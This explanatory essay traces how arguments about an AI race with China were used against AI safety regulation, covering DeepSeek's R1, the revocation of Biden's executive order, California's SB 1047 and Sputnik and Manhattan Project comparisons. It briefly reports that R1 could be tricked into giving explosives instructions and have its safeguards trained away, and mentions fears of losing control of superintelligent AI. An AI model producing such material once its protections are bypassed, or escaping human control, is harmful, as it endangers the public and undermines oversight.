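# How "beat China" arguments were used against AI safety regulation in 2025

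## The China argument and the DeepSeek release of January 2025

The China argument is the claim that a government should drop or weaken a rule on artificial intelligence because the rule would help China overtake the United States, or the West in general. In 2025 technology companies, their lobbyists and many officials used it against AI safety regulation, meaning binding rules intended to reduce serious harm from AI systems. Such rules may require a company to test a model before release, disclose the results, report incidents or accept liability for damage.

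The China argument draws on a broader view, the race frame, which holds that the United States and China are in an AI contest that only one of them can win. People can hold this view without accepting the China argument, and some want more regulation because of the race.

### The argument in five steps

People who use the China argument seldom spell it out. In its strongest form it runs as follows.

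1. China is racing for the same goal. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article on a news site that covers AI policy. The heads of several Chinese companies have said they are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most intellectual work. If America slows down, then, the technology arrives anyway and China has it first.

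2. The lead is small. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, put it at three to six months in early 2025, in an interview reported in Fox News' *China is 'hot on our heels' in AI race*. On those numbers, a rule that delayed American progress by a single month would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead.

3. Rules slow American firms. Testing and legal review take staff and time, and small companies feel the cost most. It grows when every state writes its own law, a situation the industry calls a patchwork. With 1,200 different AI laws in the states, Sacks said in January 2026, the country could lose the race, as Fortune (2026) reported.

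4. Chinese firms escape them. An American statute has little hold on a laboratory in Hangzhou, above all one that gives its models away for download. Beijing has AI rules of its own but can loosen them when they get in the way. In 2023 it dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI, as the law professor Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, recounts.

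5. Losing would be worse than the harm the rules prevent. The investor Marc Andreessen has called Chinese global dominance the greatest single risk of AI. A fuller version comes from Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. Dario Amodei heads the American AI company Anthropic, and he expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, most likely in 2026 or 2027. If both countries had it, he wrote, China could turn more of its talent and industry to military uses and pull ahead in everything. If only America and its allies had it, a temporary lead might become a lasting one, because AI would help to build better AI. Next to a permanent defeat, the harm that a testing rule might prevent looks small and repairable.

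The conclusion depends on all five steps. It fails if a rule causes no significant delay or if Chinese firms carry the same burden, even if the race is real. It also depends on an unstated premise that Abiri calls the durable lead assumption, which is that a head start will last once gained. Scholars dispute several of these premises. Amodei held the same view of the race but wanted tighter export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and related technology abroad. His essay contains no argument against domestic safety rules.

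### Eight days in January

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone could download and run. On the same day, hours after returning to the White House, Donald Trump revoked the executive order on AI that Joe Biden had signed in October 2023.

Biden's order was the closest thing the United States had to federal AI safety regulation, and it was fairly light. According to Defense One (2024), developers of powerful general-purpose models had to share safety test results and other information with the government. The legal basis was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law. Most of the rest of the order was directed at federal agencies, which had to safeguard their own use of AI and help set standards. Companies didn't need a licence or government approval to release a model.

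Three days later Trump signed a replacement, *Executive Order 14179* (White House, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". It gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and directed them to find and undo anything in Biden's programme that obstructed this policy. The order does not contain the word "China". Eric Gastfriend of the nonprofit Americans for Responsible Innovation told Fortune (2025) that agencies had frozen their work under the old order by the time Trump signed the new one.

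All this happened before most people had heard of DeepSeek. By Monday 27 January, its free assistant had overtaken ChatGPT in downloads from Apple's app store. That day, shares in Nvidia, whose chips most AI developers use, fell by just under 17%. Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss* put the loss at $593 billion, and The Edge Singapore put it at $589 billion. Either figure was the largest one-day loss in value by any company on Wall Street. Investors feared that if a start-up could follow the leading AI companies this closely at such low cost, those companies were overspending on chips.

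Andreessen called R1 AI's "Sputnik moment". Trump called it a wake-up call for American industry (Meyer, 2025, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*). But when a reporter asked him whether DeepSeek threatened national security, he said no and called it "a very good development" because AI would now cost less (Internet Governance Project, 2025).

That Monday, Sacks posted that R1 showed the race would be very competitive and that Trump had been right to rescind Biden's order, which "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". He added in brackets: "Obviously not." Fox Business' *Trump crypto czar praises ending of Biden-era executive order* quotes the post at length. In it, Sacks makes the second, third and fourth steps of the China argument and offers R1 as the proof.

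### What R1 was, and what it proved

R1 is a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how DeepSeek made it. The company started with DeepSeek-V3, a language model it had released a month earlier, and gave it problems in mathematics, coding and logic whose answers a computer could check. The model attempted each problem 16 times. A program scored the attempts, and training made the model more likely to produce responses like those that scored above the average for that problem. This method did not require people to write examples of reasoning for the model to copy.

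During this training, an early version, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics contest for school students. Its reasoning was difficult to read and mixed English and Chinese, so the team added readable examples and further rounds of training. The finished R1 scored 79.8% on the same contest. Guo and colleagues rated its built-in safety as moderate, about level with OpenAI's GPT-4o. They conceded that users could trick it into producing dangerous material, such as plans for making explosives, and that anyone who downloaded it could remove its protections through further training.

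R1's American counterpart was OpenAI's o1, which had appeared in preview in September 2024. Sacks thought the two were basically comparable, and Amodei agreed that R1 essentially reproduced o1. That put DeepSeek about four months behind on this kind of model. Amodei warned against giving the gap too much weight, because the new training method was at a stage where a little spending produced large gains and several companies could catch up at once. He was more impressed by V3, which he said performed close to American models seven to ten months older. Amodei had reasons to play down DeepSeek's achievement, since his company competes with it and he was arguing for chip controls, but he also had inside knowledge of what such models cost.

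DeepSeek's low reported costs had frightened investors. The company said it had spent only $5.6 million developing its model, Fortune (2025) reported. Meyer noted that this figure excluded earlier research and failed experiments. Amodei wrote that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so the like-for-like saving was several-fold, far below the ratios in the headlines. He estimated that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was already falling about fourfold a year, which put V3 on the trend at best. DeepSeek also reportedly owned some 50,000 advanced Nvidia chips, worth about $1 billion. For the first time, Amodei wrote, the company demonstrating the expected fall in cost was Chinese.

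R1 was therefore good evidence that the American lead was small, but almost no evidence that Biden's order had slowed American companies. OpenAI had still reached R1's level first, with o1, which it released while the order was in force. DeepSeek said that its biggest bottleneck was access to chips, which has nothing to do with safety rules in either country. Sacks's "obviously not" was also too quick, since, as Meyer pointed out, China had recently adopted extensive safety regulations for its AI companies.

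### States, Congress and preemption

The next president could cancel Biden's order with a signature. Broad rules for companies would need an act of Congress, and Congress had passed none, so most of the American fights of 2025 were about state laws.

The US Constitution lets the federal government and the states regulate the same company. States have a general power to legislate for the health, safety and welfare of their people, and they don't need federal permission to use it. Congress has only the powers the Constitution lists, but its power over interstate commerce is broad enough to cover almost any AI product. A valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it.

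Preemption is the overriding of state law by federal law. Congress can preempt state law expressly, by writing into a statute that no state may enforce a certain kind of rule. Courts can also infer preemption when a company could not obey both laws at once, or when Congress has regulated a subject so fully that it left no room for state rules. A preempting statute may replace state standards with a federal one, or block them without replacing them. The moratorium that Congress debated in 2025 would have barred states from enforcing their own AI laws for a fixed period.

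A president cannot preempt state law alone. He can order the Justice Department to sue a state, or tell agencies to attach conditions to federal grants where a statute allows it, but the state's law stands until Congress or a court overrides it. Congress also finds it hard to act, because most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, which usually requires support from both parties. Certain budget bills can pass with a simple majority, so legislators are tempted to add unrelated measures to them.

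### Telling a cause from a pretext

An argument can be common in a debate without affecting the outcome. The China argument drove an outcome if the outcome would probably have been different without it, and merely justified the outcome if other causes were enough. We can't observe 2025 without the argument, but four tests can help: timing, variation, other causes and consistency. The revocation of Biden's order is a convenient case to try them on because Sacks tied it so closely to R1.

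Trump promised at a rally in Iowa in December 2023 to cancel Biden's AI executive order on "Day One", according to The Washington Times (2024). The Republican platform repeated the pledge in July 2024, and Trump carried it out a week before markets reacted to R1. So R1 cannot have caused the revocation. But the China argument is also older than R1. In July 2024 Andreessen, explaining on a podcast why he supported Trump, complained that America was hamstringing itself "while China lights up on this". His business partner Ben Horowitz said the two had discussed the AI proposals with Trump over dinner, Fortune (2024) reported. They first endorsed Trump that summer, months after the Iowa promise.

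Comparing places or periods in which the China argument was equally present can show whether it determined the outcome. Biden's officials worried about China at least as much as Trump's. Axios reporters quoted by Transformer found that every background conversation with Biden's senior team came back to it. That team responded with export controls and kept the AI order. Fear of China was evidently not enough to end the order, though the argument could still have been decisive once other factors had nearly settled the matter.

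The stated reasons for revoking Biden's AI order are the first place to look for causes other than the China argument. In Iowa, Trump paired his promise to cancel the order with a ban on using AI to censor Americans. The platform complained of "Radical Leftwing ideas" as well as obstacles to innovation. Trump then revoked the order as one of 78 orders and memoranda in The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Its statement of purpose covers diversity programmes, immigration and climate policy, but mentions neither AI nor China. Politicians tend to record the reasons that sound best, so a stated reason is weak evidence of their motives by itself, but the omission of an argument as popular as the China one is stronger evidence.

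People apply the China argument consistently if they still use it when it works against their interests. Sacks, who invoked China against Biden's order, also argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than to push China into building its own. That position is coherent, but it also suits chip sellers, and Amodei, who also argued from the race with China, reached the opposite view. Clearer evidence about consistency came in June 2026, when Trump signed an order inviting companies to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in the one he had revoked. The review is voluntary, but the administration also required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities.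 People were still worried about China at the time. Consistency is mainly evidence of sincerity, and an insincere argument can still persuade other people.

On this evidence, the China argument was used to justify revoking Biden's order but did not cause the revocation. Trump had promised it for more than a year, largely on free speech and partisan grounds, and he revoked the order along with 77 other executive actions. A week later, DeepSeek's R1 gave his advisers a better reason for the revocation.

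## Before DeepSeek: the race story and California's SB 1047 in 2024

When David Sacks cited DeepSeek's R1 as proof that safety rules helped China, he was repeating an argument that technology executives had been making to Congress since at least 2018. The idea of an AI race with China, which the argument relied on, was about a year older. By 2024, companies and investors were using the argument against California's SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release.

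### The race story from 2017 to 2023

China's 2017 plan to lead the world in AI alarmed Americans in technology and defence. In a sponsored article in The Atlantic, the contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race. That year Sam Altman of OpenAI told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch, according to Transformer, which cites The New Yorker for the episode. Proposals for an American AI Manhattan Project followed in 2024.

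Altman wanted money, but Mark Zuckerberg used the race with China to resist regulation. In 2018 he testified to the Senate after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. He said that if Congress restricted American work in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors". In his prepared notes, which Abiri quotes, he planned to answer proposals to break up Facebook by arguing that this would strengthen Chinese companies. He was resisting privacy and monopoly rules, four years before ChatGPT, but his reasoning was the same as in the later China argument.

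In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, drew different conclusions from the same race. It recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending, more federal research money and tighter export controls on chip-making equipment. Export controls are themselves a form of regulation, and in October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad ones on the advanced chips and chip-making equipment that China could buy.

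Marc Andreessen brought the race with China into the debate over AI safety regulation in June 2023. His 7,000-word essay, which called Chinese dominance the greatest risk of AI, was an attack on "doomers", as Gordon (2023) reported in *‘Don’t let the thought police suppress A.I.,’ argues Marc Andreessen*. A month later, he said his conversations with Washington policymakers "go very differently" once China comes up, according to Mollman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen says his A.I. policy conversations in D.C. ‘go very differently’*. He said people who had favoured regulating AI would switch to saying that American companies had to succeed and "we need to beat the Chinese", according to Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy magazine.

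Andreessen is not a neutral judge of how persuasive he is. The journalist Shakeel Hashim made a similar claim to Responsible Statecraft, saying that experienced lobbyists talk about China a lot "because it works". But he inferred this from how often they do it, and lobbyists also repeat arguments simply because making them has no downside.

Hashim edits Transformer, so his remark gives little independent support to its article. Much of the early history above also comes from that article, which draws on a forthcoming paper that its author wrote with Hashim, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Coleman Snell. The article discloses that Transformer's main funder is Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks that is now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation also funds the Tarbell Center, where the author is a resident journalist. The article criticizes groups close to its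 backers, listing two think tanks that Open Philanthropy funded among those that shaped Biden's race policy, although these funding ties might lead a reader to expect sympathy for AI safety regulation.

### "AI nationalism" in the Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) provides evidence of how far the race frame had spread in Congress. It examines six hearings on AI oversight, with about 15 hours of testimony, that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the witnesses by the interests they represented, grouped passages of testimony into recurring themes, and wrote memos on the assumptions that speakers shared. Her findings section lists ten of sixteen participants as coming from the technology industry, though her methods section gives a total of 21 witnesses.

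She found three assumptions that industry witnesses often voiced and senators took up. The first two were that AI would bring enormous benefits and that nobody could stop it. She calls the third "AI nationalism", the belief that American companies advance the country's culture, values and interests by building AI. William Dally of Nvidia, for example, asked senators to weigh national security and the risk of AI misuse against "preserving the U.S. lead". Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, worried that Chinese AI would reinforce the Communist Party's values, and wanted AI that strengthened open markets and democracy.

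One of Leach's examples fits the China argument badly. Rijul Gupta, who ran a company called Deep Media, told senators that something had to be done but cautioned them against "adopting regulations that China has put in place". He presented China as regulating too much and the American way as leaving more to the market, whereas the China argument assumes that Chinese companies escape the rules. Both views favor light regulation at home, and Leach reasonably groups them because her subject is national feeling. But a senator who agreed with Gupta had not necessarily accepted that safety rules would lose the race. Leach also illustrates her themes with representative quotations instead of counting them, so her study shows that members of both groups talked this way but not how many votes it changed.

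### How people worried about AI risk helped to build the race frame

Some of the people who framed AI as a race were not seeking fewer rules. Jason Matheny had researched existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) at Oxford before he worked at Schmidt's commission. Transformer, citing WIRED, names him as one of a handful of people behind the 2022 export controls. After ChatGPT came out that November, several of Biden's senior officials came to believe that AGI might arrive soon and suddenly, and that whoever had it first would dominate permanently.

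*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) helps explain why fear of AI and fear of China often go together. One doctrine it describes, the "dominance doctrine", holds that the first country or company to build superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, will gain overwhelming power over everyone else. Another, the "extinction doctrine", holds that people will probably lose control of such a system altogether. The two largely agree about how fast AI will advance and how powerful it will become, but disagree about whether its makers can control it. Someone who is unsure about that can fear both outcomes, and may want America to be both ahead and careful.

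The case for dominance rests on the feedback loop that Amodei described, in which AI helps to build better AI. If this packed a year of progress at today's pace into each month, a rival three months behind would be three years behind by today's measure. The leader could use that gap to build hacking tools, drone swarms and missile defences strong enough to undo an opponent's nuclear deterrent, so a lead that looks trivial in an ordinary industry could seem worth almost any sacrifice. Even Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the race to decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction", has granted, in a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, that AI might at some point let a leader hold its advantage indefinitely.

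Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave the best-known version of this case in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness". He thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible" and that a lead of only months could be decisive. He called for a trillion-dollar programme of chips, data centres and power stations to stay ahead of China. His plan left international safety rules until America was clearly going to win. America would then offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in exchange for limits on the spread of superintelligence and common safety norms. Shortly after publishing the essay, he started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. He may well believe his argument, but he also earns money if it persuades others. The fund now manages more than $1.5 billion, according to Transformer.

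Altman returned to the subject in The Washington Post in July 2024. According to OpenAI's summary, he suggested sharing American AI with allies and developing countries to align it with democratic values and keep the United States in the lead. Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed a tougher approach that year in "Machines of Loving Grace", an "entente" strategy that he credited to a draft from the think tank RAND. A coalition of democracies would build powerful AI quickly while denying its rivals the necessary chips. It would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits if they became liberal democracies. Those that refused would face a militarily superior alliance. Amodei hoped this might lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies kept the upper hand they had gained at the end of the Cold War.

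The three men agreed that America and its allies should lead, but that left open how to regulate American companies. Altman's company, OpenAI, opposed SB 1047, while Amodei's company, Anthropic, cautiously supported it, as did Elon Musk, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

### What SB 1047 required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill applied to models that cost more than $100 million to develop, and required developers to test them for catastrophic risks before release. Its supporters had in mind dangers such as cyberattacks and help with making biological weapons, as Maginative's *OpenAI Joins Opposition to California’s AI Safety Bill* explains.

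Developers would also have had to submit their safety plans to the state's attorney general and be able to turn off any model they directly controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if such a model caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) describes these duties. The bill would also have created a state body, the Board of Frontier Models, to oversee developers, placed some duties on companies that rented out computing power for training, and protected whistleblowers.

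Under the early August draft, a first violation could bring a fine of 10% of what the developer had spent on computing power for the model, and later violations 30%. The draft also required developers to describe a model's risks in a certificate signed under penalty of perjury. Legislators substantially amended the bill later that month, as acknowledged in a letter published by House Science Committee Democrats, and then passed it by a wide margin.

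The testing would have been partly familiar to the leading American laboratories, which had already made voluntary safety commitments. OpenAI wrote that the commitments surrounding Biden's order reinforced its existing practices. The bill would have added liability and a state official with the power to enforce a company's promises. Wiener regarded that enforcement as the point of the bill. Voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public", he said in a statement from his office after the bill failed.

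### The campaign against the bill

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, as did Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and eight California Democrats in the US House of Representatives, according to Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* (2024). The start-up investor Y Combinator had criticised the bill earlier. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, called it "well-intentioned but ill-informed" (Silicon Republic's *Nancy Pelosi latest to oppose California AI safety bill* (2024)). These opponents had many different complaints, and China was prominent in only some of them.

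The China argument was most prominent in advertising against the bill. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Marc Andreessen co-founded, paid for the website stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their state assembly representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". SIIA (2024) and the Consumer Technology Association, two trade associations, made the point more vaguely in a letter asking the governor for a veto, arguing that the bill would undermine innovation, hurt California's economy and weaken national security. A coalition that wrote through NetChoice (2024), another industry group, had a different fundamental objection, which was that the state would be regulating the development of models instead of their misuse.

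Andreessen Horowitz's 14-page letter to Wiener, dated 2 August, gave China much less space than the website had. It set out seven objections under headings that do not mention China. Andreessen Horowitz (2024) complained of burdens on start-ups, the threat of perjury charges, new civil liability, damage to the state's economy, vague drafting, the shutdown requirement and unfairness to open-source models. The firm also thought the bill was unconstitutional. China appears in two passages. Early on, the firm wrote that Chinese companies were "rapidly catching up" and that this was the worst time for new burdens. Later it warned that developers might leave for other states and countries, "including China".

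That second warning is hard to take seriously. The firm gave no example of an American developer moving to China, and the companies it named had gone to places such as Texas and North Carolina. Its letter also argued that developers could avoid the bill by leaving California, because it would not apply to them elsewhere. If that was right, California would lose jobs and tax revenue when a laboratory left, but the United States would lose little to China beyond the time the move took.

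The claims about start-ups also drew criticism. In *Lies and deception*, the journalist Lovely called Andreessen Horowitz's campaign misleading because a bill aimed at models costing more than $100 million would barely affect small companies. The firm said several of its start-ups had raised more than that to train models, but a company can raise $100 million without spending it all on one model. Its better reply was that the draft bill had no cost threshold for modified copies of a large model, which many small companies use.

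OpenAI's letter of 21 August was closer to the arguments companies would make in 2025. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told Wiener that the federal government should regulate the most capable models because they affected national security and competitiveness. He argued that federal agencies had the experts on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and that states would dilute that expertise if they competed for the same people. He wanted federal policies instead of "a patchwork of state laws", though he thought states could still legislate on subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

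OpenAI (2024) mentioned China once, where Kwon wrote that a clear federal framework would help America "maintain its competitive advantage against countries like China". This is a milder claim than the one on the website, because Kwon was arguing that federal rules would help in the race. He praised Biden's executive order and noted that OpenAI had endorsed a bill to give the new US AI Safety Institute the backing of Congress. Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He had a point, because Congress had passed no broad AI rules and was not about to. A California legislator who followed Kwon's advice would in practice have been choosing no binding rules at all.

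The most careful objections came from Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee. Her letter to Wiener of 7 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024) does not contain the word "China". She worried about American competitiveness, mainly because developers might stop publishing open-source models if they were liable for what others did with them. Her main objection was that the science was not ready, so the bill would make companies follow standards and evaluations that did not yet exist. She also objected that it concentrated on hypothetical catastrophes while discrimination, misinformation and deepfakes were already doing harm. On 15 August she and seven colleagues wrote to the governor, again arguing that methods for understanding AI risks were in their infancy.

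### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the state senate, Newsom (2024) argued that selecting models only by size and cost could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be equally dangerous or worse. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model. It would apply stringent standards to a large system even when it performed basic functions, whereas Newsom wanted rules that considered whether AI was making critical decisions or handling sensitive data. He also wanted any framework to rest on evidence about what AI systems could do and how that was changing.

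He never mentioned China or any other foreign competitor. He wrote proudly that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he worried about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement", but he did not connect this with a race between countries. Others did. Michigan Public (2024), for instance, reported that the rules could burden AI companies "as Silicon Valley competes in the global AI race", though his message contains nothing similar.

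Newsom rejected OpenAI's main argument, which was about the role of the states. He disagreed with those who said California had no part in regulating AI's national security implications, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing. The table compares his reasons with those in the three letters to Wiener.

| Objection to SB 1047 | Andreessen Horowitz | Lofgren | OpenAI | Newsom |
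|---|---|---|---|---|
| China would benefit | Yes, in two passages | No | Once, in support of federal rules | No |
| Security risks are a federal matter | No | No | Main objection | Rejected |
| The science or standards are not ready | In part | Main objection | No | Yes |
| The size threshold is wrong | Yes, it would catch start-ups | No | No | Yes, it would miss dangerous small models |
| Innovation would suffer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, briefly |

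Andreessen Horowitz feared that the bill's threshold would soon cover too many models, while Newsom feared that it covered too few. Lofgren's position was much closer to his. Both wrote of the need to "guard against demonstrable risks to public safety". Officials share stock phrases, so this doesn't prove that he took his reasoning from her, but it is the clearest link between any of the three letters and the veto. In House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Commends Governor Newsom for Veto*, Lofgren welcomed the decision and repeated that rules should rest on empirical data. She added that the federal government should handle the issue, a position Newsom had just declined to endorse.

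Newsom may have had motives that he left out of his veto message. Some of California's most important companies and politicians opposed the bill. He asked Fei-Fei Li, a prominent AI researcher, to lead a group that would propose new safeguards. Li had founded an AI start-up that had raised $230 million, and she had opposed the bill, arguing that it would harm American innovation, as Fortune (2024) reported. All of this could have influenced Newsom even if he gave no thought to China. If fear of China did influence him, he had little reason to hide it, because the argument would have made a veto that favoured large companies look patriotic.

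The legislature's vote is another reason to doubt that the argument had much influence in California. Members had heard the same warnings about China and passed SB 1047 anyway. A year later, after DeepSeek had greatly intensified those warnings, Newsom signed a narrower safety law, SB 53.

The China argument therefore probably did not drive the veto of SB 1047. The industry's economic weight, the opposition of leading Democrats and doubts about the bill's design were enough to explain it. Opponents used the China argument against the bill, especially in advertising aimed at the public, but the governor did not use it to justify his veto.

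## Comparisons with Sputnik and the Manhattan Project

In July 2024, while California's legislature was considering SB 1047, allies of Donald Trump were drafting an executive order to start a series of AI "Manhattan Projects" for the military. The original Manhattan Project was the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. Six months later, DeepSeek's R1 model prompted comparisons with Sputnik, the satellite that the Soviet Union put into orbit in October 1957, before America had one. In both cases the American government responded to a rival with a huge public programme, but many who cited these episodes in 2025 wanted fewer rules for private companies.

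### Manhattan Projects in the 2024 campaign and in Congress

The draft order combined military spending with deregulation. According to The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch ‘Manhattan Projects’ for Defense* (2024), it would have ordered an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations" and set up "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models. Staff of the America First Policy Institute, a nonprofit led by former Trump officials, worked on the draft, though the institute said the document was not its official position and the campaign did not adopt it. More military spending on AI was likely to benefit contractors such as Palantir and Scale AI, whose executives had supported Trump.

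In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission asked for the spending without the deregulation. Congress had created the commission in 2000 to advise it on the security risks of trade with China. The first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* was "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission wanted Congress to fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. It also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, the highest priority, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others.

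All 12 commissioners voted for the report. They had held six hearings that year, including one on emerging technologies but none specifically on AGI. One commissioner, Jacob Helberg, was also an adviser to Palantir's chief executive. Their recommendation did not ask Congress to repeal or block any AI safety rule.

### The "Sputnik moment" of January 2025

*Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’* (Hetzner, 2025) reported Andreessen's remark on the morning of 27 January. Trump made his "wake-up call" remark to Republican lawmakers in Florida that evening. The Daily Wire's *‘Should Be A Wake-Up Call’* quotes the passage at length. Trump began with the order he had signed a week earlier, "revoking Joe Biden's destructive artificial intelligence regulations", so that companies could concentrate on being the best instead of "the most woke". He then called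 DeepSeek's cheaper method "a positive" and ended by promising to "unleash our tech companies".

He made deregulation sound like the answer to a Chinese advance by discussing Biden's rules and DeepSeek together, though he did not claim that the rules had helped DeepSeek catch up.

Alex Rampell, a partner at Andreessen's investment firm, connected them more directly that Friday. In *Why DeepSeek Is a Gift to the American People* (Rampell, 2025), he recalled that after Sputnik the federal government began "an expensive crash program" and that Americans were on the moon by 1969. But he recommended a quite different approach, open-source development and "low regulatory burdens". He also accused Biden of trying to ban open-source models by executive order, though the order contained no such ban.

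Rampell's main evidence about the effects of regulation came from China. He said the number of start-ups founded there fell from 51,302 in 2018 to about 260 in 2024, which he blamed on "regulatory overreach" and an increasingly restrictive business environment. If he was right, R1 came from a country more heavily regulated than the United States, so it is poor evidence that regulation causes a country to lose the AI race.

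Other commentators disagreed about how large the shock was. Zakaria, in *DeepSeek has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, thought DeepSeek was in some ways a bigger deal than Sputnik because a private company had produced it rather than a state space programme. A year later, Siegler, in *DeepSought*, called it a Sputnik moment that "sputtered", since investors' fears that cheap open models would displace expensive American ones had not come true.

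### The Energy Department and the Genesis Mission

The US Department of Energy, whose laboratories grew out of the Manhattan Project, revived that comparison in April 2025. In *DOE Identifies 16 Federal Sites Across the Country* (2025), Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the race for AI dominance "the next Manhattan project". The department was offering data centre developers federal land, with fast-track permits for new power stations, including nuclear ones, and hoped to have the first sites running by the end of 2027. Wright used the phrase again in July in *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*, which cited Trump's orders on faster permits for data centres and on advanced reactors.

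This deregulation applied to construction and energy. A company could get a data centre permit in half the time and still have to test the models it trained there.

Trump came closest to the historical model on 24 November 2025, when he signed *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). The order described a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" as part of a "race for global technology dominance". It directed the Energy Department to build a platform combining its national laboratories' supercomputers with the government's scientific data. AI agents would use the platform to test hypotheses and automate research. Energy Secretary Chris Wright had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific problems, in fields such as nuclear fusion and biotechnology, and 270 days to try to show the platform working on one of them. Outside researchers would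 need security vetting.

The Genesis order mentions neither China nor AGI, and it removes no rules on AI. Even so, the House Republican Policy Committee explained it to members partly by recalling that Trump had revoked Biden's "burdensome requirements" in January. Genesis also came with no new money, because only Congress can appropriate funds. Technology companies had been preparing for a different order against state AI laws, according to Morrison Foerster's *Executive Order Establishes “Genesis Mission” to Accelerate AI-Driven Scientific Discovery*. Trump signed that order in December.

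### What the government did after 1942 and 1957

The US government responded to Sputnik by spending money and creating institutions, and lighter regulation of rocket companies played no significant part in the response. In 1958 Congress founded NASA and passed the National Defense Education Act, which paid for student loans, graduate fellowships and better teaching of science, mathematics and foreign languages. The Pentagon set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency, which later funded the forerunner of the internet. By the mid-1960s NASA was spending more than 4% of the federal budget.

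The Manhattan Project was even further from a free market. The army ran it, censored workers' letters and told most workers only what their jobs required. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) puts its cost at about 0.4% of American GDP. After the war, Congress gave the government a monopoly on nuclear material.

Michael Kuiken, who proposed the AGI programme to his fellow commissioners, defended the comparison in an interview with Axios (2025). He said that the Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon programme "were all contracts with industry", and that the AGI programme would need contracts with AI companies too. He was right that companies did much of the work. DuPont, for instance, built and ran the reactors at Hanford, Washington, that made plutonium for the bomb. But the government owned the plants and paid DuPont a fee of one dollar above its costs, and DuPont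 couldn't sell the plutonium to anyone else. An AI company with a federal contract would presumably still own its models and sell to other customers.

Wright's plans for faster permits have more historical support. The army took land and built on it faster than today's environmental reviews and public hearings would allow. But the government took those shortcuts for its own programme, which it controlled almost completely, and the Energy Department is still cleaning up the contamination at Hanford. The shortcuts are a weak precedent for excusing private companies from safety duties.

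People could nonetheless use these episodes to argue for deregulation because a comparison with Sputnik implies that a rival is ahead and time is short, without settling who should respond or how. In 2025, companies were expected to respond. Meyer reported that days before DeepSeek upset the markets, Trump had announced a $500 billion plan for AI infrastructure that private investors would pay for. If companies do NASA's job with their own money, the government can still help by providing land and power, or by removing rules. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) stated that for America to keep its lead, the private sector "must be unencumbered by bureaucratic red tape". Removing rules can also be faster than creating a new NASA, because it can take a single signature rather than years of votes in Congress.

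### Sabotage, loss of control and the case against racing

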